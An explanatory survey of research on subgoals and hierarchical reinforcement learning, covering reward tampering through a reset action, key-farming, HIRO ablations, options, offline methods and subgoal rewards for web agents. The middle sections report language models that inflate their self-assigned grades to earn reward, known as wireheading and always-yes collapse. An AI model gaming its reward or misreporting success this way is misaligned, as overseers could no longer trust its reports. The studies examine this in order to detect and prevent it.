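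Metoyer checked this by replaying the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts. The lowest total return was 1.42 with *g* = 1/160 and 1.19 with *g* = 1/40. At the fastest growth rate, *g* = 1/20, the shortest solution returned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, but dropping the key once and picking it up again raised the lowest return to 0.97. So every layout has a solution that returns more than any way of leaving the task unsolved. The calculation assumes that the whole layout is visible, while the agent sees only a 7×7 area in front of it.

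### Adding a reset

MiniGrid's "done" action normally does nothing in DoorKey. In some runs, Metoyer changed the action so that it set all three needs to zero, and the agent received the usual reward for reducing them. Taking this action is tampering because it changes only the numbers used to compute the reward.

The cap still holds because a reset is just another way to lower *D*. The best plan uses the reset only once or twice. The agent presses it on the first step, immediately collects 0.75, and then goes to the goal. On some layouts, it presses the reset again just before arriving. On every layout, the best route of this kind had a return of at least 1.46.

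The agents trained with PPO for two million steps, with 20 seeds per setting. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO used advantage normalization. This is the routine rescaling mentioned earlier, which adjusts PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected, based on the spread of those estimates within a small batch.

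| DoorKey setting | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1/160, normalization on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| *g* = 1/160, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| *g* = 1/40, normalization on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| *g* = 1/40, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All settings | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Both columns use the same seeds and the same seven actions, and differ only in what "done" does. With normalization on, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding the slower-growing reward raised that number greatly when the agent could satisfy it only through the task, but lowered it when the agent could satisfy it directly. With normalization off, none of the 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone, so those rows cannot show whether the resettable reward was worse than no intrinsic reward. In KeyCorridor, which agents otherwise solved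 every time, none of the 20 agents with the reset succeeded.

### A learner that never finds the best policy

These agents didn't press the reset especially often. The typical agent pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when they grew fast, compared with 14% for an agent choosing uniformly at random. The median entropy of the policies, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven actions.

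When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the capped reward, but their total return was less than half of what the best solutions earn. The agents had therefore failed to maximize their training reward, which did not favor what they did.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. A random policy presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which keeps the needs low and collects nearly all the reward the cap allows before any learning. The many small rewards for relief then compete with the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when normalization puts both on a common scale.

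The formula also means that a reset removes most of the reward for the key and the door. If the last reset was 7 steps ago and *g* is 1/160, picking up the key earns (7/160)², or about 0.002, instead of 0.25. This loss can't fully explain the result. An agent that loses its subgoal rewards should do about as well as one trained on the task reward alone, and with normalization on, agents trained that way solved the task in 11 runs, not 1, so the resets seem to do some other harm as well.

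The training logs fit the idea that these agents never learned the task, rather than learning it and then giving it up. Of the 77 agents that reached the goal at least once but failed in the end, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before getting worse.

### Charging for the reset

A charge for each press restored the task. Metoyer tried this with *g* = 1/160 and normalization on:

| Cost per press | Solved | Median share of steps spent on the reset |
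|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A random policy makes 91 presses in each full-length episode, so a penalty of 0.1 per press would take about 9 from its return, far more than it could ever earn. A penalty of 0.01 would take only about 0.9. On a smaller grid, where the best policy can be calculated exactly, the optimal agent gains 0.012 from tampering and stops tampering once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 per press. The real agents changed their behavior at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but there were no runs at intermediate values.

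Agents penalized 0.1 for pressing the reset learned more slowly than agents with no reset, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode. The penalty also depends on recognizing every act of tampering, which was easy here because tampering was a single known action.

### Why the reward helped without the reset

The agents may have solved the task in all 20 runs because growing needs put them under time pressure, or simply because they were rewarded for the right subgoals. With *g* = 0, a need that reaches zero stays there, so the agent is rewarded at most once for the key, once for the door and five times for new views. These agents first solved the task after a median of 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for *g* = 1/160 and 222,000 for *g* = 1/640. Metoyer had predicted that growing needs would speed up learning, but found no evidence that they did. In a separate control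 that rewarded each event once per episode, agents also solved the task in all 20 runs.

Removing the grasp and open needs eliminated the advantage. Agents with only the explore need solved 11 of 20 runs at *g* = 1/640 and none at 1/160, while agents with a simple novelty bonus that counted views within each episode solved 17 of 20. Most of the benefit therefore came from one-time rewards for a key and a door that a person already knew were on the way to the goal. This is the same kind of help that Zhai and colleagues measured with their checkpoints, not evidence that an agent can find such subgoals for itself.

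### Farming the key

Without a reset, some agents farmed the grasp need by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. This differs from tampering because each pick-up really happens. Metoyer counted an agent as farming if it averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode at the end of training. With normalization on, no DoorKey agents farmed at *g* = 1/640 or 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

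Farming produced no net intrinsic reward. At *g* = 1/20, a need left alone for four steps grows from 0 to 0.2, so relieving it earns 0.04, which only cancels the penalty for its growth. Meanwhile the other two needs rose almost to 1. The agents that farmed had an intrinsic return between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, far below the 0.75 they could have earned.

With normalization off, none of the agents farmed this reward. In all 20 runs, they did farm a fixed bonus given for every event without limit, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. So normalization let agents learn from the task reward alone, but it also let them farm a reward that didn't make farming worthwhile. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end, and every agent solved the task.

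Giving the reward only once per episode removes the reason to farm it but would not prevent tampering. With *g* = 0, pressing the reset once would bring every need to zero and leave no reward for the key or the door for the rest of the episode. Metoyer did not run that combination.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of four rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One failed prediction was that a formula combining growth rate, discount factor and bonus size would predict farming. Lowering the discount factor should have nearly eliminated farming, but 7 of 10 agents farmed either way. Another was that farming sets in because agents discover it before they find the goal. Starting some early episodes in the goal room should then have helped, but 10 of 20 agents still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the change. Metoyer also wrongly expected agents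 to keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and farming to persist in KeyCorridor.

The results in both environments supported the hypotheses that the reset would displace the task. Most of the hypotheses that failed were about why and when agents farm or tamper, so the causes of the collapse are much less certain than the collapse itself.

The experiments also cover only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. PPO normally includes a small incentive for random behavior. Metoyer did not vary this incentive, although the failed policies were almost random. People chose the three events, and the program that detected them missed door changes during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel environments, with unknown effects on training.

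### When the agent grades itself

An agent that writes its own subgoals in words may also have to decide whether it has reached them. It can then earn the reward by reporting success, even if it hasn't reached them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles.

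In the Selfgrade condition, the model answered, graded itself between 0 and 1, and received that grade as its reward. In the Honest condition, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In the Control condition, it received the outside reward and did not grade itself. Comparing Selfgrade with Honest separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence.

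Here, unlike in DoorKey, tampering is the best policy. A model that always gives itself a reward of 1 earns a discounted total of 1 / (1 − γ), the maximum possible. If honest grades average at most *r* < 1, grading honestly loses at least 1 − *r* per step on average. When the model always gives itself 1, its answer doesn't affect the reward, so it has no incentive to answer well.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under Control. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by an average of 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. The 0.55 may therefore overstate the model's overconfidence. The 0.37 difference between Selfgrade and Honest is better evidence that the reward inflated the grades. On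 film reviews, where the right answer is clear, grades under Selfgrade exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20.

Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may pursue both sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had. The experiment is also an extreme case, because most subgoal designs keep some task reward.

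### Checklists, late collapse and small penalties

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to subgoals. They turned each prompt into a checklist and rewarded a language model for the fraction of items its response met. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

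The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 73.9% to 84–85% when separate, larger models judged its responses during training. When the model judged its own responses, its score fell to 55.1% after 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". The same network writes and judges the responses, so training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of making the responses better.

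Freezing the judge is not enough if the judge is poor. With a fixed copy of the original model as judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, no better than at the start. The best self-judging version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. It used eight votes per item, trained the judge partly on examples with known answers, and penalized the judge for approving items in responses that failed overall.

Judging success is also harder when it depends on things the agent cannot see. *S3Gym* (2026) had seven language models score their own moves in text-based games. In five games, the models correctly judged whether a move had earned a reward 82–88% of the time, partly because most moves earned nothing. In a game that required them to track many chess pieces, they were right about 50% of the time.

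Self-grading can also work well for a while and then fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a model according to how likely it was to answer "Yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Accuracy on school math problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with claims that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the judgments of four models didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer for 1% of problems largely prevented it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar late collapse when a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

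Self-judgment did help in a design that gave it less influence. In *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a strategy at the start of each task and afterward flagged any steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped it succeed. Each flag subtracted 0.1 from that step's reward. The model still received the task reward, and its judgments could not add to it. If the model had flagged nothing, it would have received the task reward alone.

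Adding these penalties raised the success rate on a simulated shopping site from 64.6% to 73.4%, but the gain on household tasks was under one percentage point. Xue and colleagues compared the flags with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and found that agreement rose from 73% before training to 90% after 50 steps. With a penalty of 1 per flag, equal to the largest possible task reward, success on the shopping site fell to 61.8%, lower than with no self-judgment.

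## What hierarchy contributed in four simulated robot tasks

HIRO's lead over a flat agent could have come from any part of its hierarchy. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the possible explanations separately. They found that most of the benefit came from better exploration, and that simpler agents could explore about as well. One of these agents matched HIRO on three of four tasks while picking its goals at random.

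Because a flat policy can already express the best behavior, any advantage of hierarchy must come from how the agent learns.

### Four possible benefits

The ant robot and two of the tasks, AntMaze and AntPush, came from the HIRO experiments. In the other two tasks, AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, the ant must push a small block to a target location. Nachum and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps with five seeds. HIRO performed best of the three hierarchical agents they tried.

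They considered four explanations, which combine two features of a manager's actions with two stages of learning:

| | Actions last many steps | Actions are meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Episodes contain fewer decisions, so reward reaches the early ones in fewer updates | It is easier to learn the value of a destination than of a set of joint forces |
| Exploration | Each random choice lasts longer and takes the robot farther | Random destinations produce more useful experience than random joint forces |

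A random walk shows why lasting choices help. Suppose a robot on a line draws each step from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 independent steps, its distance from the start is typically about √100, or 10. If it draws a new step only every ten steps and repeats it for the other nine, the typical distance is 10 × √10, or about 32.

### Separate horizons for training and exploration

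HIRO uses a single number, normally 10, for both how many steps each subgoal lasts and how many steps each of the manager's training updates covers. Nachum and colleagues split it into two settings and varied one at a time.

In AntMaze and AntPush, the agent solved the task adequately only when the manager's updates covered more than one step, but making them longer still had no clear benefit. Longer-lasting subgoals during exploration tended to help on every task except AntMaze. Even when the manager chose a new subgoal at every step, HIRO often made progress that the flat agent could not, so the length of the manager's actions explained only part of the gap between them.

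### A flat agent with the hierarchy's experience

To separate the effects of exploration and training, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each agent collected its own experience, but 30% of the shadow agent's training data came from HIRO. The shadow agent should also do well if HIRO's advantage came from the experience it collected, but HIRO should stay ahead if the manager's actions made learning easier.

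Some versions of the shadow agent also used multi-step returns, which add up several rewards before relying on an estimate of the future:

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+n}, \pi(s_{t+n}))$$

With *n* = 3, one update carries information back three steps instead of one. This gives a flat agent some of the benefit that a manager gets from updates covering ten steps.

The shadow agent worked best with *n* = 3, performing about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze. Multi-step returns alone were not enough, since a flat agent that used them without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

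This experiment shows that a flat policy can learn the tasks from good data, but it is weaker evidence about where that data came from. Once HIRO has learned a task, its experience includes successful attempts, which the shadow agent can learn from much as it would from demonstrations. If hierarchical training made HIRO successful, the shadow agent benefited from it too, so a stronger test has to leave the hierarchical agent out.

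### Flat agents that explore for several steps at a time

Nachum and colleagues built two agents for this test, both using multi-step returns. Explore & Exploit has one policy that learns from the task reward and another that learns to reach goals. Every few steps, the agent randomly picks which policy acts, choosing the goal-reaching one 20% of the time. The goals come from a random process, so no manager learns to choose them. Switching Ensemble has no goals and instead trains five policies on the task reward, randomly picking one to act every few steps.

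Explore & Exploit performed about as well as HIRO on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did so on every task except AntPush. Both agents almost always performed better when they switched policies less often than every step. They used the same number of environment steps as HIRO and half as many training updates.

These results are stronger evidence against the manager than against subgoals. Explore & Exploit still rewards a policy for reaching goals that the agent generates, but it does not learn which goals to choose. Switching Ensemble uses no subgoals. It failed in AntPush, where Explore & Exploit succeeded, which suggests that pursuing goals helped there beyond the effect of switching between policies. In AntBlockMaze, Switching Ensemble succeeded and Explore & Exploit failed, so neither method fully replaces HIRO.

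The flat agents also kept one feature of a hierarchy, a separate network for each policy. When Nachum and colleagues merged each agent's networks into one with several outputs, performance fell for HIRO and both alternatives, and it fell most for Explore & Exploit and HIRO.

Nachum and colleagues decided in advance that goals in all these experiments would be positions on the floor. Random goals may work well when every goal is a place the robot could walk to, but much less well when an agent also has to discover which features of the world matter. The study covered a few hierarchical designs and one kind of robot, and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks. Nachum and colleagues also note that sparser rewards might require other ways of exploring.

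### Doorways that led away from the goal

An earlier study, *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008), also concluded that options matter mainly through exploration, but found that they can easily make exploration worse. Its agent started in the upper-left room of a four-room grid with 104 cells and earned 1 for reaching a goal in the lower-right room. Four options each led to a different doorway, and each result was an average over 50 runs.

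At the time, most methods for finding subgoals learned each option's policy by replaying stored steps. Jong and colleagues suspected that replay caused much of the gain. After 20 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, they gave one agent the doorway options, with policies learned through replay. Another agent got no options but made the same number of replay updates on the task itself. The two improved equally, and both did much better than an agent that continued with ordinary Q-learning. Replay cannot explain HIRO's lead in the later study, because the flat agents in that study also used it.

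Jong and colleagues then gave an agent perfect doorway options from the first episode, and it learned more slowly than an agent with no options. Before it finds the goal, all its estimates are zero, so it chooses at random among four basic moves and up to four options. The goal is at least five steps from any doorway, and every option takes the agent back to a doorway. To reach the goal from a doorway, the agent therefore has to choose at least five basic moves in a row. The chance of choosing five in a row is about 1 in 28, and the moves also have to go in the right direction.

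The same options sped up learning when the agent got them only after 20 episodes, or when it could not use them in the goal's room. The room restriction required knowing where the goal was. Options also helped when they replaced the basic moves outside that room, because the agent then had to learn what to do in at most 28 cells. But an agent that must discover such a restriction would first have to explore the other rooms, which could cancel the speedup.

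When the agents started with high estimates, which made them explore systematically, options no longer helped or hurt. Agents with and without options learned equally fast, even when one option led straight to the goal, because an agent still had to try the worse actions often enough to learn that they were worse.

Automatically discovered options have had similarly mixed effects. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that one kind, called covering options, greatly improved learning on a race track but slowed it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The algorithm computed these options from a complete map of each task.

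### Fewer decisions, but more choices

Adding skills shortens the route to the goal in decisions, but it also gives the agent more choices at each one. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, analyzed this trade-off for tasks with predictable moves and a reward only at the goal. They defined one measure for the difficulty of learning from existing experience and another for the difficulty of exploration:

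$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A|\, \mathbb{E}[d(s)], \qquad J_{\text{explore}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(s)]$$

Here |*A*| is the number of available actions, including skills, *d*(*s*) is the length of the shortest solution from state *s*, and *q*(*s*) is the chance that random choices solve the task from there.

Suppose a task has four actions and a single solution of 12 steps. Its learning difficulty is 4 × 12 = 48, and random choices produce the solution about once in 4¹², or 17 million, attempts. Adding four skills gives the agent eight choices at each decision and shortens the solution to six decisions. The learning difficulty is still 8 × 6 = 48, but random choices now produce the solution about once in 8⁶, or 262,000, attempts, which is 64 times as often.

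If the skills don't shorten the solution, they only add choices, and exploration difficulty and learning difficulty usually both increase. Li and colleagues proved that skills are better suited to reducing exploration difficulty than learning difficulty, and that fixed sequences of actions can increase either one in some environments. A combination of the two measures predicted how much experience four learning algorithms needed, across 32 sets of actions in each of four puzzles and grid worlds.

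### Subgoals without exploration

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchy also helps in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and does not explore. Better exploration therefore cannot be its only benefit. On a large ant maze, a hierarchical method called HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method that learned values in the same way. Multi-step returns cannot explain HIQL's lead either, because it learns those values from one-step updates.

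Discounting makes actions hard to compare when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, being 12 steps away instead of 10 lowers a state's value by 0.018. Being 502 steps away instead of 500 lowers it by only 0.00013, a difference that estimation errors can easily hide. A worker with a nearby subgoal has a much clearer signal.

Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by training a flat policy to prefer actions that made progress toward a subgoal. Its success rate was 55%, so a clearer signal seemed to account for much of the gap but not all. They attribute the rest to the data, because a recorded path is more likely to contain good actions for reaching a place a few steps ahead than a distant goal.

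They then designed a method, SAW, that uses subgoals only in training. It first learns a policy for reaching nearby places and then trains a flat policy for distant goals to imitate it. Subgoals that bring the agent closer to the final goal count more. If *V*(*s*, *g*) is the value of state *s* for reaching goal *g*, the weight on a subgoal *w* is

$$e^{\beta\,[V(w, g) - V(s, g)]}$$

where β controls how strongly the method favors the better subgoals. The subgoals are states that actually appear later in the recorded paths, so no network has to generate them. After training, the flat policy acts without any subgoals.

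SAW succeeded 73% of the time in the largest ant maze, compared with 65% for HIQL. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, SAW succeeded 35% of the time and HIQL 12%. These averages cover eight seeds, although the HIQL figures come from an earlier benchmark paper. Subgoals helped with training here, but a flat policy kept the benefit.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found that more data does not solve the problem of long tasks. They trained four standard flat methods on up to a billion recorded steps. All four failed completely on a task in which a robot arm moves eight cubes, and much larger networks did not fix this. Park and colleagues attribute part of the failure to one-step updates, which copy any error in the next state's estimate into the current state's estimate, so errors build up over a long task.

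Multi-step returns improved results substantially, which agrees with the shadow experiment. But SHARSA, which also uses subgoals to shorten the policy's task, had the best results overall. This suggests that hierarchy can provide benefits that multi-step returns don't when tasks are very long. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify from the data.

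### Credit assignment in small mazes

de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a training benefit in agents that explore for themselves. Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. They used small grid worlds and stored each value in a table, so that a network could not generalize from one goal to another. Each configuration ran with 200 seeds.

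The hierarchical agents used the same kind of relabeling as HAC, so an update could link a state directly to one the agent reached several steps later and ignore the actions in between. The flat methods tested cut off credit when the agent took an action its current policy would not choose.

Hierarchical agents generally found shorter routes than flat ones. To test whether this was only because reward traveled farther back in each update, de Vries and colleagues adjusted the settings to make it travel equally far in every agent. They also ran a version in which the flat policy collected the training data. The advantage remained in both cases, although extra levels seemed to add less when the flat policy collected the data.

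This is limited evidence against the view that hierarchy helps training only through multi-step returns. Flat agents that sent reward back as far as possible were competitive, especially in the smaller mazes. De Vries and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the updates from the benefit of combining many policies that could each reach a different place. Their method keeps a policy for every state at every level, so it would not scale to a robot like the ant.

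The hierarchy also made early exploration worse in some cases. On a 20×20 grid with three-step updates, the first training episode averaged 3,064 steps for the flat agent, 5,176 with two levels and 8,010 with three. The lower levels soon learned to reach whatever state they were given, while the top level was still choosing at random. The agent therefore became good at reaching unhelpful states, much like the agent with perfect doorway options.

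### Subgoals in ordinary language

In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023), the manager gives the worker written instructions. In a 3D world, the agent has to place a key of the right color on a sensor to open a gate and reach an apple. Two easy tasks have one key in plain view, while two hard ones include distracting objects, so the agent has to look around before choosing.

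Ahuja and colleagues first recorded pairs of people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The hierarchical agent had a worker and a manager. The worker learned to imitate the people who carried out the instructions, and its training then stopped. The manager gave the worker an instruction every eight steps and learned from both the recorded instructions and the task reward. A flat agent with the same data learned to imitate the recorded actions, predict the instructions and collect the task reward.

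The hierarchical agent learned both the easy and the hard tasks, while the flat agent learned only the easy ones. Both agents had the same amount of data, so extra data does not explain the difference. Better exploration may still explain it, because the manager tried out different instructions while the flat agent tried out individual movements. The result therefore does not conflict with the findings on exploration.

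The manager also needed both the human data and the task reward. It learned none of the tasks when trained on the reward alone, or when trained only to imitate instructions. The agent chose its own subgoals during a task, but it had learned what useful subgoals look like from human examples.

### The cost of sticking to a subgoal

Committing to a subgoal for several steps helps an agent explore, but it also prevents the agent from switching subgoals partway through. Suppose a robot is heading for one doorway when a random slip leaves it next to a better one. If it must finish its current subgoal first, it can't switch to the better doorway right away. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) divides the resulting loss into two parts.

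They compare three two-level agents with the same options. The first return below, *J*<sub>A</sub>, belongs to an agent whose manager trains to choose afresh at every step and does so in use. For *J*<sub>B</sub>, the manager trains to finish each option but may choose afresh in use. For *J*<sub>C</sub>, it finishes each option in both training and use. Liu and Jing prove that

$$J_A \geq J_B \geq J_C, \qquad J_A - J_C = (J_A - J_B) + (J_B - J_C)$$

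The difference *J*<sub>A</sub> − *J*<sub>B</sub> is the loss from training the manager for the wrong way of acting, and *J*<sub>B</sub> − *J*<sub>C</sub> is the loss from finishing options unnecessarily after training. In a small grid world where each step costs 1, the three returns are −8, −11 and −12, so training accounts for 3 of the 4 points lost. The manager trained to choose afresh gets the lowest return, −14, if it then has to finish every option.

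The theorem assumes that each manager is optimal for the way it was trained and that the options stay fixed. It also allows both losses to be zero. It compares ways of using one hierarchy, so it does not show how that hierarchy compares with a flat agent.

Liu and Jing measured the same differences in trained agents on a four-room grid. In the slip version, each attempted move had a one in three chance of taking the agent to a random neighboring cell instead. In the teleport version, each attempted move had a one in three chance of sending the agent to a random cell anywhere in the grid, and the agent could still slip. The table gives the average steps to the goal for ten trained policies per setting.

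| Setting | Finishes every option | Chooses afresh only in use | Trained to choose afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Letting the manager choose at every step helped without any retraining, and training for it helped more. The agents in the last column still finished their options while collecting experience, and only their training targets were calculated as if the manager would choose at every step. Agents that chose at every step from the start of training learned less well in the two settings Liu and Jing highlight, which fits the finding that longer-lasting actions help exploration.

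The gains were less consistent on robot tasks. Letting HAC's managers choose subgoals afresh during use raised success from 49.1% to 72.1% on a randomized ant task, but by only two or three percentage points on three other tasks. A related change to an option-based agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, raised average returns from 2,257 to 2,269 with two options and from 2,111 to 2,268 with eight. Both differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 500 to 700.

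### When reuse repays the cost

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) notes that learning to reach subgoals can, in the worst case, take as much work as solving the whole task. In the revised version of their survey, Klissarov and colleagues make it their central question whether the benefits outweigh this work, and over what period.

A simple calculation gives the break-even point. Let *D* be the cost of discovering the subgoals and learning to reach them, *F* the cost of learning each task with a flat agent, and *H* the cost of learning each task once the skills exist. The hierarchy pays for itself after *n* tasks if

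$$D + nH < nF, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{D}{F - H}$$

If discovery takes 5 million steps and then reduces the training needed for each task from 2 million steps to 500,000, the agent will have used fewer total steps by the end of the fourth task than it would have without discovery. If the skills make learning no faster, so that *H* is at least as large as *F*, discovery never reduces the total number of steps.

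An agent can reduce *D* by drawing on existing data or a pretrained model, which Klissarov and colleagues consider a particularly promising use of hierarchy. The agent with written instructions did this, although the effort of recording people still has to be counted somewhere. Computation matters as well as experience. A manager that decides every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions as one that decides at every step, so the more responsive agents in the four-room grid also need more computation.

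The value of *F* needs the same care because a flat agent does not have to start from nothing on each new task. A policy like SAW's can pursue many goals after one round of training. If only the hierarchical agent can reuse what it has learned in a test, subgoals will appear responsible for a benefit that a flat agent might also provide.

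## Subgoal rewards for a web-browsing language model

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a Google DeepMind method for training a language model to use websites. A stronger pretrained model writes the subgoals, and the model being trained earns a reward for progress through them. The subgoals are not fully self-generated, because the agent that pursues them has no part in choosing them.

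The agent works in WebArena, a closed set of websites that includes a forum, a code-hosting site, a store and a map. At each step it receives the instruction, its past actions and a simplified version of the page's code, and it outputs one action, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box. The task reward is 1 if another language model judges the finished task a success, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures of existing agents by type and found that in 42–49% of them, the agent got stuck in a loop partway through the task.

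### From subgoals to a reward

For each task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the instruction and a screenshot of the starting page, and writes a fixed number of subgoals, normally four. In one task, the agent must find the grand total of a particular invoice. The subgoals are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total. After the agent attempts a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro also checks which subgoals the agent had met by each step.

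If progress simply meant the share of subgoals met, it would jump by a quarter each time and stay flat in between. MiRA fills in the gaps with straight lines. Suppose the agent meets subgoal *j* of *K* at step *t*<sub>j</sub> and the next one at step *t*<sub>j+1</sub>. The progress label for a step *t* between them is

$$p_t^* = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}\right)$$

The last line runs to the end of the attempt, even if the agent met the final subgoal earlier, so progress keeps rising while the agent checks and submits its answer.

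These labels exist only for finished attempts. To estimate progress in any situation, MiRA trains a network called the potential critic, *P*, to predict the label from the instruction, the past actions and the current page. The critic learns only from successful attempts, since a failed attempt may contain detours that lead nowhere. The change in its prediction then becomes an extra reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha \left[ P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t) \right]$$

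The weight α is 0.3. Suppose the agent finds the invoice total in ten steps and the critic predicts every label exactly:

| Steps | What the agent does | Progress | Progress reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Opens the invoices section | 0 to 0.25 | 0.0375 |
| 3–4 | Searches for the invoice | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.0375 |
| 5 | Opens its details | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 6–10 | Finds the total at step 8, submits it at step 10 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.015 |

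The progress rewards add up to 0.3, and the agent gets another 1 for success. If it went back to the store's front page at step 6, an accurate critic would lower its estimate, and the agent would lose some of its progress reward.

A second critic, *V*, estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed and learns only from final outcomes. MiRA combines the two critics into a target for each action:

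$$A_t = \lambda \left[ r'_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \right] + (1 - \lambda) \left[ G_t - V(s_t) \right]$$

Here *G*<sub>t</sub> is the discounted sum of the rewards *r′* from step *t* onward, and λ sets the balance between looking one step ahead and using the whole attempt. Training makes actions with a positive target more likely and actions with a negative target less likely. It runs in six rounds, each favoring new tasks similar to those the agent failed in the previous round.

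### Do the subgoals track success?

Wang and colleagues compared the subgoals each attempt met with whether the attempt succeeded. Among attempts that met every subgoal, 79% succeeded (the precision). Those successes made up 60% of all successful attempts (the recall). Meeting every subgoal is therefore a strong sign of success but not a requirement. A successful attempt may be missing a subgoal because the agent took a valid route that skips it or because the checker overlooked it. An agent may also meet all four subgoals and then give the wrong answer.

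Two other measures use the share of subgoals met. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.84. This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt met more subgoals than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. A score unrelated to success would give 0.5. Kendall's tau, which was 0.46, also compares pairs of attempts. It adds pairs in which the attempt that met more subgoals had the better outcome and subtracts pairs in which it had the worse one. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, but an outcome with only two values produces many ties, which keep tau below 1 even when the subgoals predict success well.

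None of these measures shows that rewarding the subgoals will help an agent learn. An agent will meet more subgoals and succeed more often on easier tasks, whether or not meeting the subgoals causes the success. Subgoals can also predict success perfectly and still be useless as rewards. If all four described the finished task, the AUROC would be 1, but the agent would earn nothing until it had succeeded. And a reward changes the behavior that produced the correlation. An agent that needs the total from an invoice will usually search for the invoice and then read it, but if searching earns a reward, the agent may search without reading.

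The check is weaker still because the attempts came from an agent that had already trained with MiRA, so they show how well the subgoals predict success for an agent that has learned to pursue them. Checking the subgoals in advance would require attempts from before that training. The correlation also depends on which model attempts the tasks. With the same kind of subgoals and the same checker, the AUROC was 0.79 for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

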